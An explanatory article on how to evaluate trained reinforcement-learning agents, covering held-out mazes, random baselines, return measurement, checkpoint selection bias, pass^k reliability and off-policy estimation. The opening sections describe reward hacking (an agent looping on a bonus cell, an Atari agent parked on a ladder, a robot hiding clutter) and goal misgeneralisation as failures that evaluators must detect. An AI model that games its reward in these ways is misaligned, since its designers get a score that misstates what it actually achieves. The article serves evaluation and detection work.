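# Testing trained agents on unseen tasks and against random baselines

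## What a high training score can and cannot mean

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts, receives a number called a reward that grades the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. These agents have beaten top professionals at Go and controlled the plasma in fusion reactors, and the companies that build large language models use the same methods to make their models better at mathematics and programming.

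A high score on the training tasks, the usual evidence that training worked, has at least five possible explanations. The agent may have learned what its designers wanted. It may have memorised the tasks, or learned some other aim that happened to earn the same reward on them. It may have exploited a flaw in the reward. Or the tasks may reward almost any behaviour, in which case the agent needed to learn very little.

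### The terms, on a maze

One example task is a maze on a grid, with a start and an exit. The agent is the program that chooses the moves. The environment is everything the agent interacts with: the walls, the exit, and the rule that moves the agent from cell to cell. At each step the agent observes the whole maze or only the nearby cells, picks one of four directions, and receives a reward, which is 10 at the exit and 0 everywhere else. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it observes. The policy may name one move or give each move a probability, and training changes it. An episode is one run of the task, which here ends when the agent reaches the exit or after 500 steps, whichever comes first.

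The episodic return is the sum of the rewards in one episode. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, counting from 0, and $T$ is the last step, then

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t .$$

Many training algorithms maximise a discounted version instead, in which later rewards count for less:

$$G_\gamma = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t , \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1 .$$

In *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, Murphy (2024) works through the case $\gamma = 0.99$, where a reward keeps 0.86 of its value if it arrives at step 15 and 0.84 if it arrives at step 17. In the maze, those two episodes have discounted returns of 8.6 and 8.4, so the agent has a reason to finish sooner. Their undiscounted returns are both 10, and so is that of an agent that reaches the exit by chance at step 499. Researchers often train agents on the discounted sum but evaluate them on the undiscounted one. In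 *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, a study of how researchers evaluate agents on Atari games, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) note that agents generally do better in such evaluations when they train on the discounted sum. "Return" without a qualifier means the undiscounted sum.

A level is one maze, which a program generates from a random number seed. The same seed always produces the same walls, and new seeds produce as many new mazes as needed. Murphy distinguishes between coping with unfamiliar positions in a maze the agent knows and coping with an unfamiliar maze. An agent may need both skills, and it can have the first without the second.

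A training run is one complete training of an agent from one random seed. This seed sets things like the starting weights of the agent's neural network, and is separate from the seeds that generate mazes. Two runs with different seeds give different agents, even if they use the same method and the same mazes.

Agents built on language models fit the same scheme. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour in AI systems, describes how developers train a large model on vast amounts of internet data and then use reinforcement learning to teach it particular skills such as coding. The model becomes an agent when software carries out the instructions it writes, such as running a command, opening a file or sending a search query. The model's text is the action, and the result it receives is the next observation. An episode might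 be one attempt to fix a bug, with a reward of 1 if the project's tests pass. Each bug would then be a level.

### The coded reward and the intended objective

Designers specify the reward, either as code or as a trained grader. The intended objective is what they want the agent to achieve, and they may never have written it down in full. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a household robot whose owner wants everything put where it belongs. The robot's reward penalises visible clutter, so it can earn that reward by hiding things under tables.

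*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) writes $R$ for the reward that the agent observes in training and $R^*$ for the intended reward, which it never observes. $J_R(\pi)$ and $J_{R^*}(\pi)$ are the average returns of policy $\pi$ under each reward. The paper discounts both returns, but the distinction does not depend on discounting. A training score estimates $J_R$ on the training levels, while the designers care about $J_{R^*}$, usually on levels the agent has not seen. To infer the second from the first, they must assume that performance carries over to new levels and that a policy that does well under the coded reward also does well under the intended one. Either assumption can fail while the other holds.

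### Five explanations of one score

Suppose an agent averages 9.5 out of 10 on its training mazes. If it has learned the intended objective, it also finds the exit in mazes it has never seen, wherever the exit is.

An agent that has memorised its training mazes has stored routes through them. Memorisation can be more extreme in the original version of the Atari test suite, where every game starts in the same state and responds identically to the same inputs. Machado and colleagues point out that an agent can score highly there by replaying a good sequence of actions, without reacting to the screen. In mazes, the degree of memorisation varies. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) trained agents on random mazes between 3 and 25 cells wide and tested them on mazes outside the training set. With 1,000 training mazes, the agents scored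 92.1 on those mazes and 68.1 on new ones. With 16,000, they scored 99.2 and 87.5, and with 128,000 they scored 99.1 on both. The last two training scores are indistinguishable, given the spread between runs, but the agents' scores on new mazes differ by more than eleven points.

Testing an agent on held-out mazes, which were used neither to train the agent nor to tune the method, exposes memorisation. The generalisation gap is the difference between mean return on training tasks and mean return on held-out tasks. An agent can lose nearly all of its performance on held-out tasks. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games with procedurally generated levels, and in one experiment trained agents on levels that always came in the same order. In most of the games, the agents became competent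 on the first several levels, but tests on randomly drawn levels showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

When reward is easy to get, an agent may score well without having learned anything that could generalise. In a maze three cells wide, with a limit of 500 steps, a policy that picks each move at random will almost certainly reach the exit, and the undiscounted return gives it the full 10 however long it takes. How much of a score can be earned without skill has to be measured. The Procgen study trained policies with the observations masked out, so that they could not see the maze. They still scored 5 out of 10 on the easy setting of its maze game and 4 on the hard one. An average of 5 on the easy mazes is therefore no evidence that an agent uses what it observes.

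An uninformed baseline is a policy that acts without using the information the task is meant to test, such as a blind policy, a random policy or one that repeats a single action. These baselines show how much reward an agent can get without that information, which testing on held-out mazes does not. An agent that wanders at random does as well on new mazes as on old ones, so its generalisation gap is about zero, like that of an agent that has mastered the task. For this reason, Keshari (2026) argues in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* that researchers should interpret every gap alongside a measured random score.

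An agent that has learned a proxy objective can competently pursue the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) altered the Procgen maze, in which a mouse looks for a piece of cheese, so that the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, though the walls still changed from level to level. When they later put the cheese in random places, the mouse still ran to the upper right corner. The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for reaching the cheese, but going to the corner earned the same return on every training maze. They saw similar behavior in CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin had always been at the end of the level during training. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* that several learned functions can fit the training data equally well and differ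 elsewhere. Which one emerges depends on the model's inductive biases and on chance, including its random starting weights.

An evaluator can tell whether an agent is pursuing the cheese or the corner by testing it in mazes with the cheese somewhere else. A hundred thousand mazes with the cheese in the corner leave the two aims as hard to distinguish as ten did. If the agent still navigates skilfully in the altered mazes but heads for the corner, the failure is called goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition requires the policy to act in a goal-directed way while earning low reward, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that they never formally define "low". An evaluator therefore has to supply a reference point, and the return of an uninformed policy on the altered mazes is a natural choice.

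In reward exploitation, also called reward hacking, the agent does what the reward encourages, but the reward is wrong. Suppose the designers try to speed up learning by adding a bonus of 1 each time the agent enters the cell next to the exit. An agent that leaves the maze collects 11. An agent that steps in and out of that cell until time runs out collects a bonus every second step, for a total well over 200, and never leaves. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* defines a policy change as reward hacking when the return under the training reward, $J_R$, rises and the return under the intended reward, $J_{R^*}$, falls. A change from the first agent's policy to the second's meets this definition.

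The invented bonus has real counterparts. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) recounts a 2018 experiment on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. The experimenters used a learned reward function that gave credit for getting close to the key, and the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there to collect more reward. With language models, the problem often lies in the learned grader. According to *Proof-of-Use* (2025), a paper on research agents that use tools, too much optimisation against such a grader can lead human judges to rate a model's output lower.

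Some flaws produce a suspicious score, such as a return of 200 in a maze where the maximum should be 11, but many do not. If a bug made the game treat one stretch of wall as the exit, the agent would walk to that wall and collect the usual reward of 10. Designers can check for such flaws by measuring the outcome they wanted separately from the reward, in this case by recording whether the agent left through the real exit. For a coding agent, that can mean running tests it never sees.

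| Explanation | Its return on new mazes from the same generator | Return of an uninformed policy there | Check that separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended objective | High | Low | None of its own |
| Memorised mazes | Falls | Low | Held-out mazes |
| Easy reward | High | High | Uninformed baselines |
| Proxy objective | High | Low | Mazes that pull the two objectives apart |
| Reward exploitation | High | Low | A measure of success independent of the reward |

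### What held-out tasks and baselines cannot settle

An agent with the intended objective, an agent with a proxy and an agent that exploits the reward give the same results in the two middle columns, which is the main limit of the two standard comparisons. Held-out mazes from the same generator have new walls, but they keep the exit in the same place and use the same flawed reward function. A proxy passes if it still works on the test mazes, and an exploit passes if the test reward has the same flaw. Beating a random policy by a wide margin doesn't distinguish the agents either, since running to a corner and circling a bonus cell both take skill that a random policy lacks. A larger test set doesn't help because it only gives a more precise estimate of $J_R$ for that generator, where all three agents have a high $J_R$.

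Neither of the two remaining checks can replace the other. When the exit is moved, the agent that heads for the corner loses its reward, because the reward is sound, so the ordinary return reveals the problem. The agent that circles the bonus cell keeps its high return wherever the exit is, as long as the bonus moves with the exit, so its failure shows only in the separate record of departures.

When return falls on altered mazes, evaluators also need to look at the agent's behaviour, because different failures can produce the same score. A mouse that gets stuck against a wall and a mouse that runs to the empty corner may both score 0. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck in one spot, which they count as a loss of capability rather than the pursuit of a wrong goal.

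More than one of these explanations can apply to the same agent. It may have memorised some mazes, head for the corner when it can't see the exit, and still recognise an exit when it sees one, so an evaluator often has to work out how much of the score each explanation accounts for. It is hardest to establish that the agent learned the intended objective, because the evidence for this is that the other explanations failed their tests, and an evaluator can test only for proxies and flaws that somebody has thought of.

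## Measuring the return of a trained agent

All of these comparisons start from an average return, and it is easy to get that average wrong. The quantity to estimate is $J(\pi)$, the mean episodic return of policy $\pi$ over some set of tasks. An evaluator runs $n$ episodes, records the return $G_i$ of each, and computes

$$\hat J(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i .$$

To measure a trained agent's return, the evaluator freezes the policy, fixes the tasks, runs full episodes, sums the raw reward in each, and reports the mean and distribution of these sums.

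### Freezing the policy

Training keeps changing the policy, so an average over training episodes mixes the returns of many different policies. To measure a single policy, the evaluator has to stop the updates. *Gym-ANM* (2021), which introduces a set of simulated electricity-grid tasks, describes a common way to do this. At regular intervals, the experimenters paused training, ran the current policy for a set number of episodes on a separate copy of the environment, and averaged the returns.

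Each evaluation episode also needs a fresh start. *Evaluation*, a documentation page about agents trained with a curriculum of tasks, warns that some software for running environments in parallel has no direct reset, which tempts people to skip this step. With language-model agents, earlier episodes may leave behind files or database entries. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduced Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 business tasks such as refunds and booking changes. Thinkingbox runs each attempt in its own isolated session, because attempts that share database rows are not separate tries.

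Even with the network's weights frozen, the policy depends on how actions are chosen from its output. Many networks output a probability for each action, and the evaluator can either sample from these probabilities or always take the most probable action. The two rules can produce very different returns. Suppose a maze agent sees only nearby cells and gives "left" a probability of 0.6 at a junction where it should go right. If it samples, it will eventually go right, but if it always takes the most probable action, it may circle until time runs out. Sampling does more harm when a single mistake is fatal. An agent that samples the safe move with probability 0.99 survives 100 such steps only 37% of the time.

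Machado and colleagues note that on Atari games, policies that occasionally take a random action tend to outscore those that always take their highest-rated action. On Procgen, Keshari found a policy that scored well above chance when its actions were sampled but below chance when they were deterministic. Software often sets this by default, without notifying the user. The standard function in *Evaluation Helper*, from the widely used library Stable-Baselines3, takes deterministic actions by default, while the research code that Keshari examined samples them. Nine of the eleven codebases make no explicit choice where they call the evaluation. An evaluator should select actions the same way the agent will in deployment, and state the method next to the score.

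### Fixing the tasks

The evaluator should choose the levels, their seeds and the number of episodes before seeing any results, and use the same choices for every policy in the comparison. Otherwise, one policy may get easier levels than another. Adding episodes until the average looks good biases the result upward.

The list should match the tasks that the claim is about. This matters most when the agent was trained on a curriculum, such as one that gives easy mazes to weak agents and hard mazes to strong ones. The training return then depends on the curriculum as well as the agent, and *Evaluation* recommends testing on uniformly sampled tasks instead, ideally held-out ones. The rest of the environment's configuration also needs to be held fixed, including the time limit and any added randomness, such as the "sticky actions" that make an Atari emulator sometimes repeat the previous move.

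### Running full episodes

An episode can end because the task is over or because the evaluator stops it. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), the paper on a standard software interface for reinforcement learning, calls these termination and truncation. In the maze, reaching the exit is termination and hitting the 500-step limit is truncation. The paper gives the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If the race ends at the finish line, a driver can cross it even if the car would crash a moment later, but if only the recording stops there, the driver has to stay in control.

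An evaluator therefore has to decide whether the time limit belongs to the task. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained agents on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. When the agent could observe how much time it had left, it learned to throw itself forward at the end of the episode. This gained it extra distance within the limit, but it would have fallen if the simulation had continued. If the designers want a robot that keeps going, a test with the same time limit gives this agent too high a score, and a longer test would reveal the fall. In another experiment, Pardo and colleagues trained an agent in episodes of only 200 steps, but had the learning algorithm treat the limit as an interruption and still count the reward expected after the last state. That agent learned to hop for at least a million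 steps.

Some tasks never end, so the evaluator has to cut them off somewhere. For discounted return, *Gym-ANM* gives a bound on the resulting error. If no reward is larger than $r_{\max}$ in size, then the rewards after step $T$ can change the discounted return by at most

$$r_{\max}\frac{\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}.$$

If rewards lie between −1 and 1, stopping an episode after $T$ steps changes its discounted return by at most $\gamma^T/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is about 37 after 100 steps, 0.66 after 500 and 0.004 after 1,000. Undiscounted return has no such bound, so a score on an endless task is hard to interpret without its time limit.

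Atari games complicate the measurement because the player usually has several lives. Machado and colleagues report that one influential group ended training episodes whenever the agent lost a life, but let evaluation episodes run until the game was over. An evaluator who reuses that training environment unchanged reports the score per life as the score per game. Machado and colleagues recommend ending episodes only when the game is over, in training as well as in evaluation.

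Running episodes in parallel can bias the average even if every episode counted is complete. Suppose an agent solves half of all mazes in 50 steps, for a return of 10, and gets stuck in the other half until step 500, for a return of 0. Its true mean return is 5. An evaluator starts 20 mazes at once, replaces each one as it finishes, and stops after collecting 10 results. About ten mazes finish at step 50, all of them successes. If fewer than ten finish then, their replacements supply more successes before any failure finishes. The evaluator therefore reports a mean of about 10.

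Short episodes finish first, so counting only the first episodes to finish biases the result. This makes the agent look better in the maze, where short episodes are successes, and worse in a game where the agent plays until it dies, because short episodes there are early deaths. The Stable-Baselines3 function avoids the problem by dividing the episodes among the parallel environments in advance. With ten episodes and four environments, each environment has a quota of two or three, and the evaluation waits until every quota is filled.

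### Summing the raw reward

The learning algorithm often receives a different reward from the one that defines the task. Atari scores vary enormously from game to game, so some training methods clip every reward to −1, 0 or 1 according to its sign. This can reverse the ranking of two agents. An agent that collects ten items worth 10 points each has a raw return of 100 and a clipped return of 10, while an agent that collects two items worth 200 points each has a raw return of 400 and a clipped return of 2. Shaping rewards, such as the bonus for entering the cell next to the maze exit, cause the same problem.

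Clipping and shaping usually happen in wrappers, layers of code around the environment. Stable-Baselines3 warns that its evaluation function measures rewards and episode lengths as they come out of these wrappers. It recommends putting a recording wrapper around the original environment before adding any others, so that it records the unaltered values.

When a training algorithm adds a discount to a task that has none, *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) treats the discount as a setting inside the agent and recommends reporting the undiscounted return. Otherwise, agents with different discount factors would be graded on different scales. An agent that reaches the maze exit after 200 steps would score about 1.3 out of 10 with a discount factor of 0.99, and about 8.2 with 0.999. If the designers care about speed, they can also report the number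 of steps, or include a time penalty in the task's reward. Discounted return is the right measure when the discount is part of the task's definition.

### Reporting the mean and the distribution

The mean return can hide differences that may matter to the agent's users. A mean of 500 points can come from an agent that always scores about 500, or from one that scores 1,000 in half of its episodes and dies immediately in the other half. An evaluator should therefore record the return, length and level of every episode. These records show whether failures are spread evenly across levels or concentrated on a few, and how many episodes reached the time limit.

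Evaluators also give the standard error, which measures how much the mean return would typically vary if they repeated the test with new episodes. For $n$ independent episodes whose returns have standard deviation $s$, the standard error is $s/\sqrt{n}$. An agent that earns 10 in half of its mazes and 0 in the rest has a standard deviation of 5, so a test on 100 mazes has a standard error of 0.5.

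Training can produce thousands of successive policies, and a published score may describe any of them. Machado and colleagues compare four rules that Atari researchers have used:

| Rule | Where the score comes from | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation after learning | New episodes with the final policy | Slow learning and poor play during training |
| Best policy | New episodes with the best-scoring saved policy | A collapse after that point |
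| Area under the learning curve | Average over the whole of training | A collapse late in training |
| Last $k$ episodes | The final $k$ training episodes | A good policy that training later destroyed |

Results on the game Centipede illustrate the differences. Sarsa(λ), an older algorithm, here combined with hand-designed features, reached a high score early in training and then lost most of it. DQN, which uses a deep neural network, had a much lower peak but was more stable. Sarsa(λ) looks better by its best policy and by the area under the learning curve, but neither measure reflects its failure to keep what it had learned.

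Machado and colleagues recommend averaging the return over the last $k$ episodes at several points in training. In their own benchmark, they average the last 100 episodes before 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames of play. They measure training in frames because good agents' episodes often last longer, so a fixed number of episodes would give those agents more training data. They want to reward algorithms that perform well while learning, and an algorithm that only explores until the final test would score badly by this measure.

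Evaluating an agent after learning is a better way to measure what the finished agent can do than using its returns from the last $k$ training episodes. Those episodes include exploratory moves and come from a policy that is still changing. They also take place on training tasks, so they can't measure the agent's return on held-out tasks.

### The best of twenty checkpoints

Developers often save copies of the agent during training, called checkpoints, test each one, and keep the one with the highest score. This is a reasonable way to choose an agent, but the winning score overstates how good that agent is, because luck in the test can help a checkpoint win.

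Suppose there are 20 checkpoints, all with a true mean return of 5, and the developers test each one on its own 100 mazes, with a standard error of 0.5. Some will score above 5 by chance and some below. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the largest of 20 lies on average 1.87 standard errors above zero. The expected best score is therefore

$$5 + 1.87 \times 0.5 \approx 5.9 ,$$

although no checkpoint is better than 5. With 5 checkpoints the excess would be about 0.6, and with 100 it would be about 1.25. Four times as many episodes per checkpoint would halve it. When the checkpoints really do differ, the winner is usually better than average and the excess tends to be smaller, but it doesn't disappear. It also distorts comparisons with a baseline that the developers tested only once, since part of the agent's lead comes from having had 20 chances.

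Machado and colleagues' remedy is to test the chosen checkpoint again in a second, independent evaluation and report only that result. If the first round used held-out mazes, the second needs new ones, because the developers used the old ones to select the agent.

### Success rates and repeated tries

On many tasks, a language-model agent either succeeds or fails. If success gives a return of 1 and failure gives 0, the mean return is the success rate, and everything above still applies. These agents usually sample their actions, so they may solve a task on one try and fail it on the next. The evaluator must therefore decide how many tries to count.

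Programming benchmarks often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent tries succeeds. This is a sensible measure when a test can pick out the correct answer from several attempts. A customer whose refund goes wrong gets little comfort from the fact that another attempt would have worked. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark that includes customer-service tasks, therefore introduced pass^k, the probability that all $k$ tries succeed. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ tries at a task, the unbiased estimates for that task are

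$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} .$$

The second formula gives the share of all possible groups of $k$ recorded tries in which every try succeeded. With 5 successes in 10 tries, pass^3 is 10/120, or 0.083. Cubing the observed success rate gives 0.125, but Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show that this method is biased upward. In effect, it counts the same successful try more than once.

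The evaluator has to calculate these numbers for each task and then average them over tasks, because they can't be derived from the overall success rate. For example, if one agent always solves the first of two tasks and never the second, and another agent solves each task half of the time, both have a success rate of 50%. The consistent agent also has a pass@2 and a pass^2 of 50%, but the erratic agent has a pass@2 of 75% and a pass^2 of 25%.

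Real agents show large gaps between these measures. Li and colleagues ran each model 20 times on each Thinkingbox task. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs and solved 47.5% of the tasks in all 20 runs. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved only about 0.03% of them in all 20 runs, so its failures must be concentrated on particular tasks. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open model, succeeded in 51.7% of runs. It solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time.

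Whether training seems to have helped can also depend on the measure. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after reinforcement learning on this kind of task. The trained version was clearly better on single tries, but the difference was not statistically significant at pass@5 and almost vanished at pass@20. This suggests that training mainly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes solve.

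### Estimating return from logged data

Sometimes running the agent is too dangerous or expensive, as with a new policy for treating hospital patients. If there are records of episodes in which another policy, the logging policy $\mu$, made the decisions, importance sampling can use them to estimate the return of the new policy $\pi$. It gives more weight to episodes that $\pi$ would produce more often than $\mu$ would, and less weight to the others.

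The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of the agent's actions and of the environment's responses. The environment responds to a given action in the same way whichever policy chose it, so its part cancels when one divides the probability under $\pi$ by the probability under $\mu$. For an episode with actions $a_t$ in situations $s_t$, this leaves

$$w_i = \prod_{t=0}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \hat J_{\text{IS}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i G_i .$$

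The evaluator doesn't need a model of the environment. The estimate is unbiased as long as $\mu$ has some chance of taking every action that $\pi$ might take.

Take a task with a single decision, where going right pays 10 and going left pays 0. The logging policy chose each direction with probability 0.5. The new policy goes right with probability 0.9, so its true mean return is 9. An episode that went right gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and one that went left gets 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If the log holds five episodes of each kind, the estimate is

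$$\frac{5 \times 1.8 \times 10 + 5 \times 0.2 \times 0}{10} = 9 .$$

If six of the ten episodes happened to go right, the estimate would be 10.8, which is more than any policy can earn. Weighted importance sampling, a common variant, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$. It gives 9.3 here and cannot exceed the largest logged return, but it is slightly biased.

The method's requirements, according to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), include complete logs of actions, their probabilities and outcomes, and the absence of unrecorded factors that influenced both the decisions and the results. Logs from a deterministic policy contain no information about the actions it never took. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) points out that collecting more logs from the same policy doesn't fix this.

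Even with perfect records, the estimate is unreliable for long episodes because the weight is a product with one factor per step. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) illustrates this with a task that has one state and two actions. The logging policy picks actions at random, and the new policy always picks the same one. Each matching action doubles the weight, and a single mismatch makes it zero. With 20 steps, only about one logged episode in a million matches throughout, and its weight is about a million. The estimate is right on average, but a typical data set contains no matching episode, so the estimate is zero.

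This can also happen when the new policy isn't deterministic. If it chooses one action with probability 0.9 at every step, as in the example above, the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.64 per step, reaching about 140 after 10 steps and nearly 20,000 after 20.

A refinement called per-decision importance sampling weights each reward only by the ratios up to that step, since later actions can't affect it. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Guo, Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) proves that its mean squared error can still grow as fast as $2^H$ for episodes of $H$ steps, and that the number of episodes weighted importance sampling needs can grow just as fast. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) adds that per-decision weighting doesn't always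 reduce the variance.

The problem is severe in practice. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 500 intensive-care patients to evaluate a policy that adjusts treatment every four hours. The effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted episodes that would be about as informative as the weighted ones, was 1.9. It was only 2.5 for a policy trained to imitate the clinicians, because small differences at each step multiply over a hospital stay. For a policy that picks treatments at random, it was 1.0, with one patient carrying almost all of the weight, so these logs can't provide a reliable random baseline either.

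Pei and colleagues estimated that their policy improved on the clinicians by 0.214, on a scale where survival counts as +1 and death as −1. They combined the weights with a learned model that predicts outcomes, and the result depends heavily on that model because there were so few effective patients. A second estimate agreed, but it is weak confirmation because it used the same model's predictions.

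Importance sampling works best when episodes are short or the new policy rarely departs from the old one. Wherever the two policies give an action the same probability, the ratio of those probabilities is 1 and adds no variance. In an example from Guo and colleagues, an update changes only a three-step routine that the agent uses once per episode, so at most three ratios differ from 1, however long the episode is.

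## How many episodes, levels and training runs a result needs

The standard error $s/\sqrt{n}$ assumes that the $n$ returns are independent. Returns from the same maze are correlated because a hard maze lowers every agent's score, and returns from the same agent are correlated because they all depend on how well its training went. An evaluator can therefore run thousands of episodes on a few mazes, or with a few trained agents, and still know little about the training method.

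### Three sources of variation

Suppose an evaluator trains $K$ agents with one method, tests them all on the same $L$ held-out mazes, and runs $E$ episodes for each agent in each maze. If somebody repeated the whole experiment, the mean return would change for three reasons. The new agents would be better or worse, the new mazes would be easier or harder, and the agents would have different luck in individual episodes. If these sources have standard deviations $\sigma_{\text{run}}$, $\sigma_{\text{level}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{ep}}$, the variance of the mean is approximately

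$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat J) \approx \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{level}}^2}{L} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2}{KLE}.$$

The first term depends only on $K$ because adding mazes doesn't correct for an unlucky set of training runs. All the agents are tested on the same mazes, so if those mazes happen to be easy, adding agents doesn't correct the resulting error.

Suppose the standard deviation is 1 across training runs, 2 across mazes and 3 across episodes, and five agents each play 500 mazes once. The variance of the mean score is 0.2 + 0.008 + 0.0036 = 0.2116, so the standard error is about 0.46. Training runs have the smallest standard deviation but account for about 95% of this variance because there are only five of them.

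| Runs | Levels | Episodes per run and level | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 500 | 10 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 500 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 50 | 1 | 0.37 |

With five runs, no number of mazes would bring the standard error below 0.447.

The formula ignores interaction between run and level. One agent may be good at wide mazes and another at narrow ones, which adds a term $\sigma_{\text{int}}^2/(KL)$ to the variance. Extra episodes in the same mazes don't reduce this term. With $\sigma_{\text{int}} = 2$, it would add only 0.0016 to the variance above, but it can matter when a test has few levels. If $E = 1$, the evaluator can't distinguish interaction from luck, and the estimate of $\sigma_{\text{ep}}$ then already includes both.

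In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) derived a similar formula without a term for shared levels and estimated its terms on five simulated control tasks. On a walking task, the variance between runs was about 80,000 and the variance between episodes about 1,900. With ten runs, testing each agent on 100 episodes instead of ten would reduce the standard error by only 0.1%. On a reaching task, where episodes varied much more than runs did, the same change would reduce it by 16%. Doubling the number of runs would reduce it by 29% on any of the five tasks.

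### One agent or a training method

Someone about to deploy a particular agent wants to know how well that agent does, so one training run is enough, and variation between runs doesn't add to the standard error. The evaluator still needs many levels, because an episode on a new level reduces the standard error more than another episode on an old one. With the same standard deviations as before, 500 episodes give a standard error of 0.16 when each uses a different maze, but 0.31 when they are divided among 50 mazes, with ten episodes in each.

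Testing even one trained agent can require many episodes. *IMP-MARL* (2023), which introduces a set of simulated infrastructure maintenance tasks, repeatedly evaluated a single set of trained networks. Estimates based on 100 episodes differed from each other by up to 10%, so the paper used 10,000 episodes in its main experiments.

When there are several episodes per level, the evaluator has to allow for the fact that they are related. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) does this with a clustered standard error, a technique from the social sciences that it applies to groups of related questions. Here, each level is a group. If $d_c$ is the sum of the differences between the scores in group $c$ and the mean of all $n$ scores, then

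$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c d_c^2} .$$

Suppose an agent plays ten episodes in each of 100 mazes, where solving a maze returns 10 and failing returns 0. It always solves half the mazes and never solves the rest. Treating the 1,000 returns as independent gives a standard error of 0.16. The clustered formula gives 0.5, the same as for one episode per maze, because the repeats added no information. When every level has the same number of episodes, averaging each level first and then applying $s/\sqrt{L}$ gives nearly the same answer.

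A claim about a training method, such as "this method produces agents that solve new mazes", covers agents nobody has trained yet, so it needs many runs, and each run counts as one observation. In the example with five agents and 500 mazes, treating all 2,500 returns as independent would give a standard error of 0.075, about a sixth of the correct value. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) avoids this mistake by averaging the three test episodes of each run, then computing an interval from the ten run averages.

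A large test set can make a result from very few runs look certain. *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026) compares two ways of training a model that answers questions about images. Pooling 21,342 question records from two seeds gives a p-value of 0.00027 for the improvement, but the p-values for the individual seeds are 0.0007 and 0.09. The paper treats its tests on single runs as comparisons of specific checkpoints. A test with thousands of questions can establish that one checkpoint beats another, but it takes more than two seeds to establish how often the method would produce a better one.

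### Intervals from a few runs

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true mean in 95% of repeated experiments. If $\bar M$ is the average of the $K$ run means and $s$ is their standard deviation, the usual interval is

$$\bar M \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt K}.$$

The multiplier $t$ accounts for $s$ being an estimate. It is 4.30 for three runs, 2.78 for five and 2.26 for ten, and approaches 1.96 as the number of runs grows. With $s = 1$, the interval extends 2.5 points on either side of the mean for three runs, 1.2 for five and 0.7 for ten. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) correctly compared run averages but used 1.96 for both five and ten runs, which made its intervals about 29% and 13% too narrow.

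The formula also assumes that run means are roughly normally distributed, which the bootstrap does not. The evaluator draws $K$ run means at random, with replacement, from the $K$ observed ones and averages them. After repeating this 10,000 times, the evaluator takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the averages as the ends of the interval.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) showed how misleading a few runs can be. They trained ten agents on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the random seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test gave $t = -9.09$ and $p = 0.0016$. Anyone who had compared a "new" method with an "old" one on those two sets of seeds would have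 reported a clear improvement. The experiment doesn't measure how common such errors are, because there are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and some will look significant by chance.

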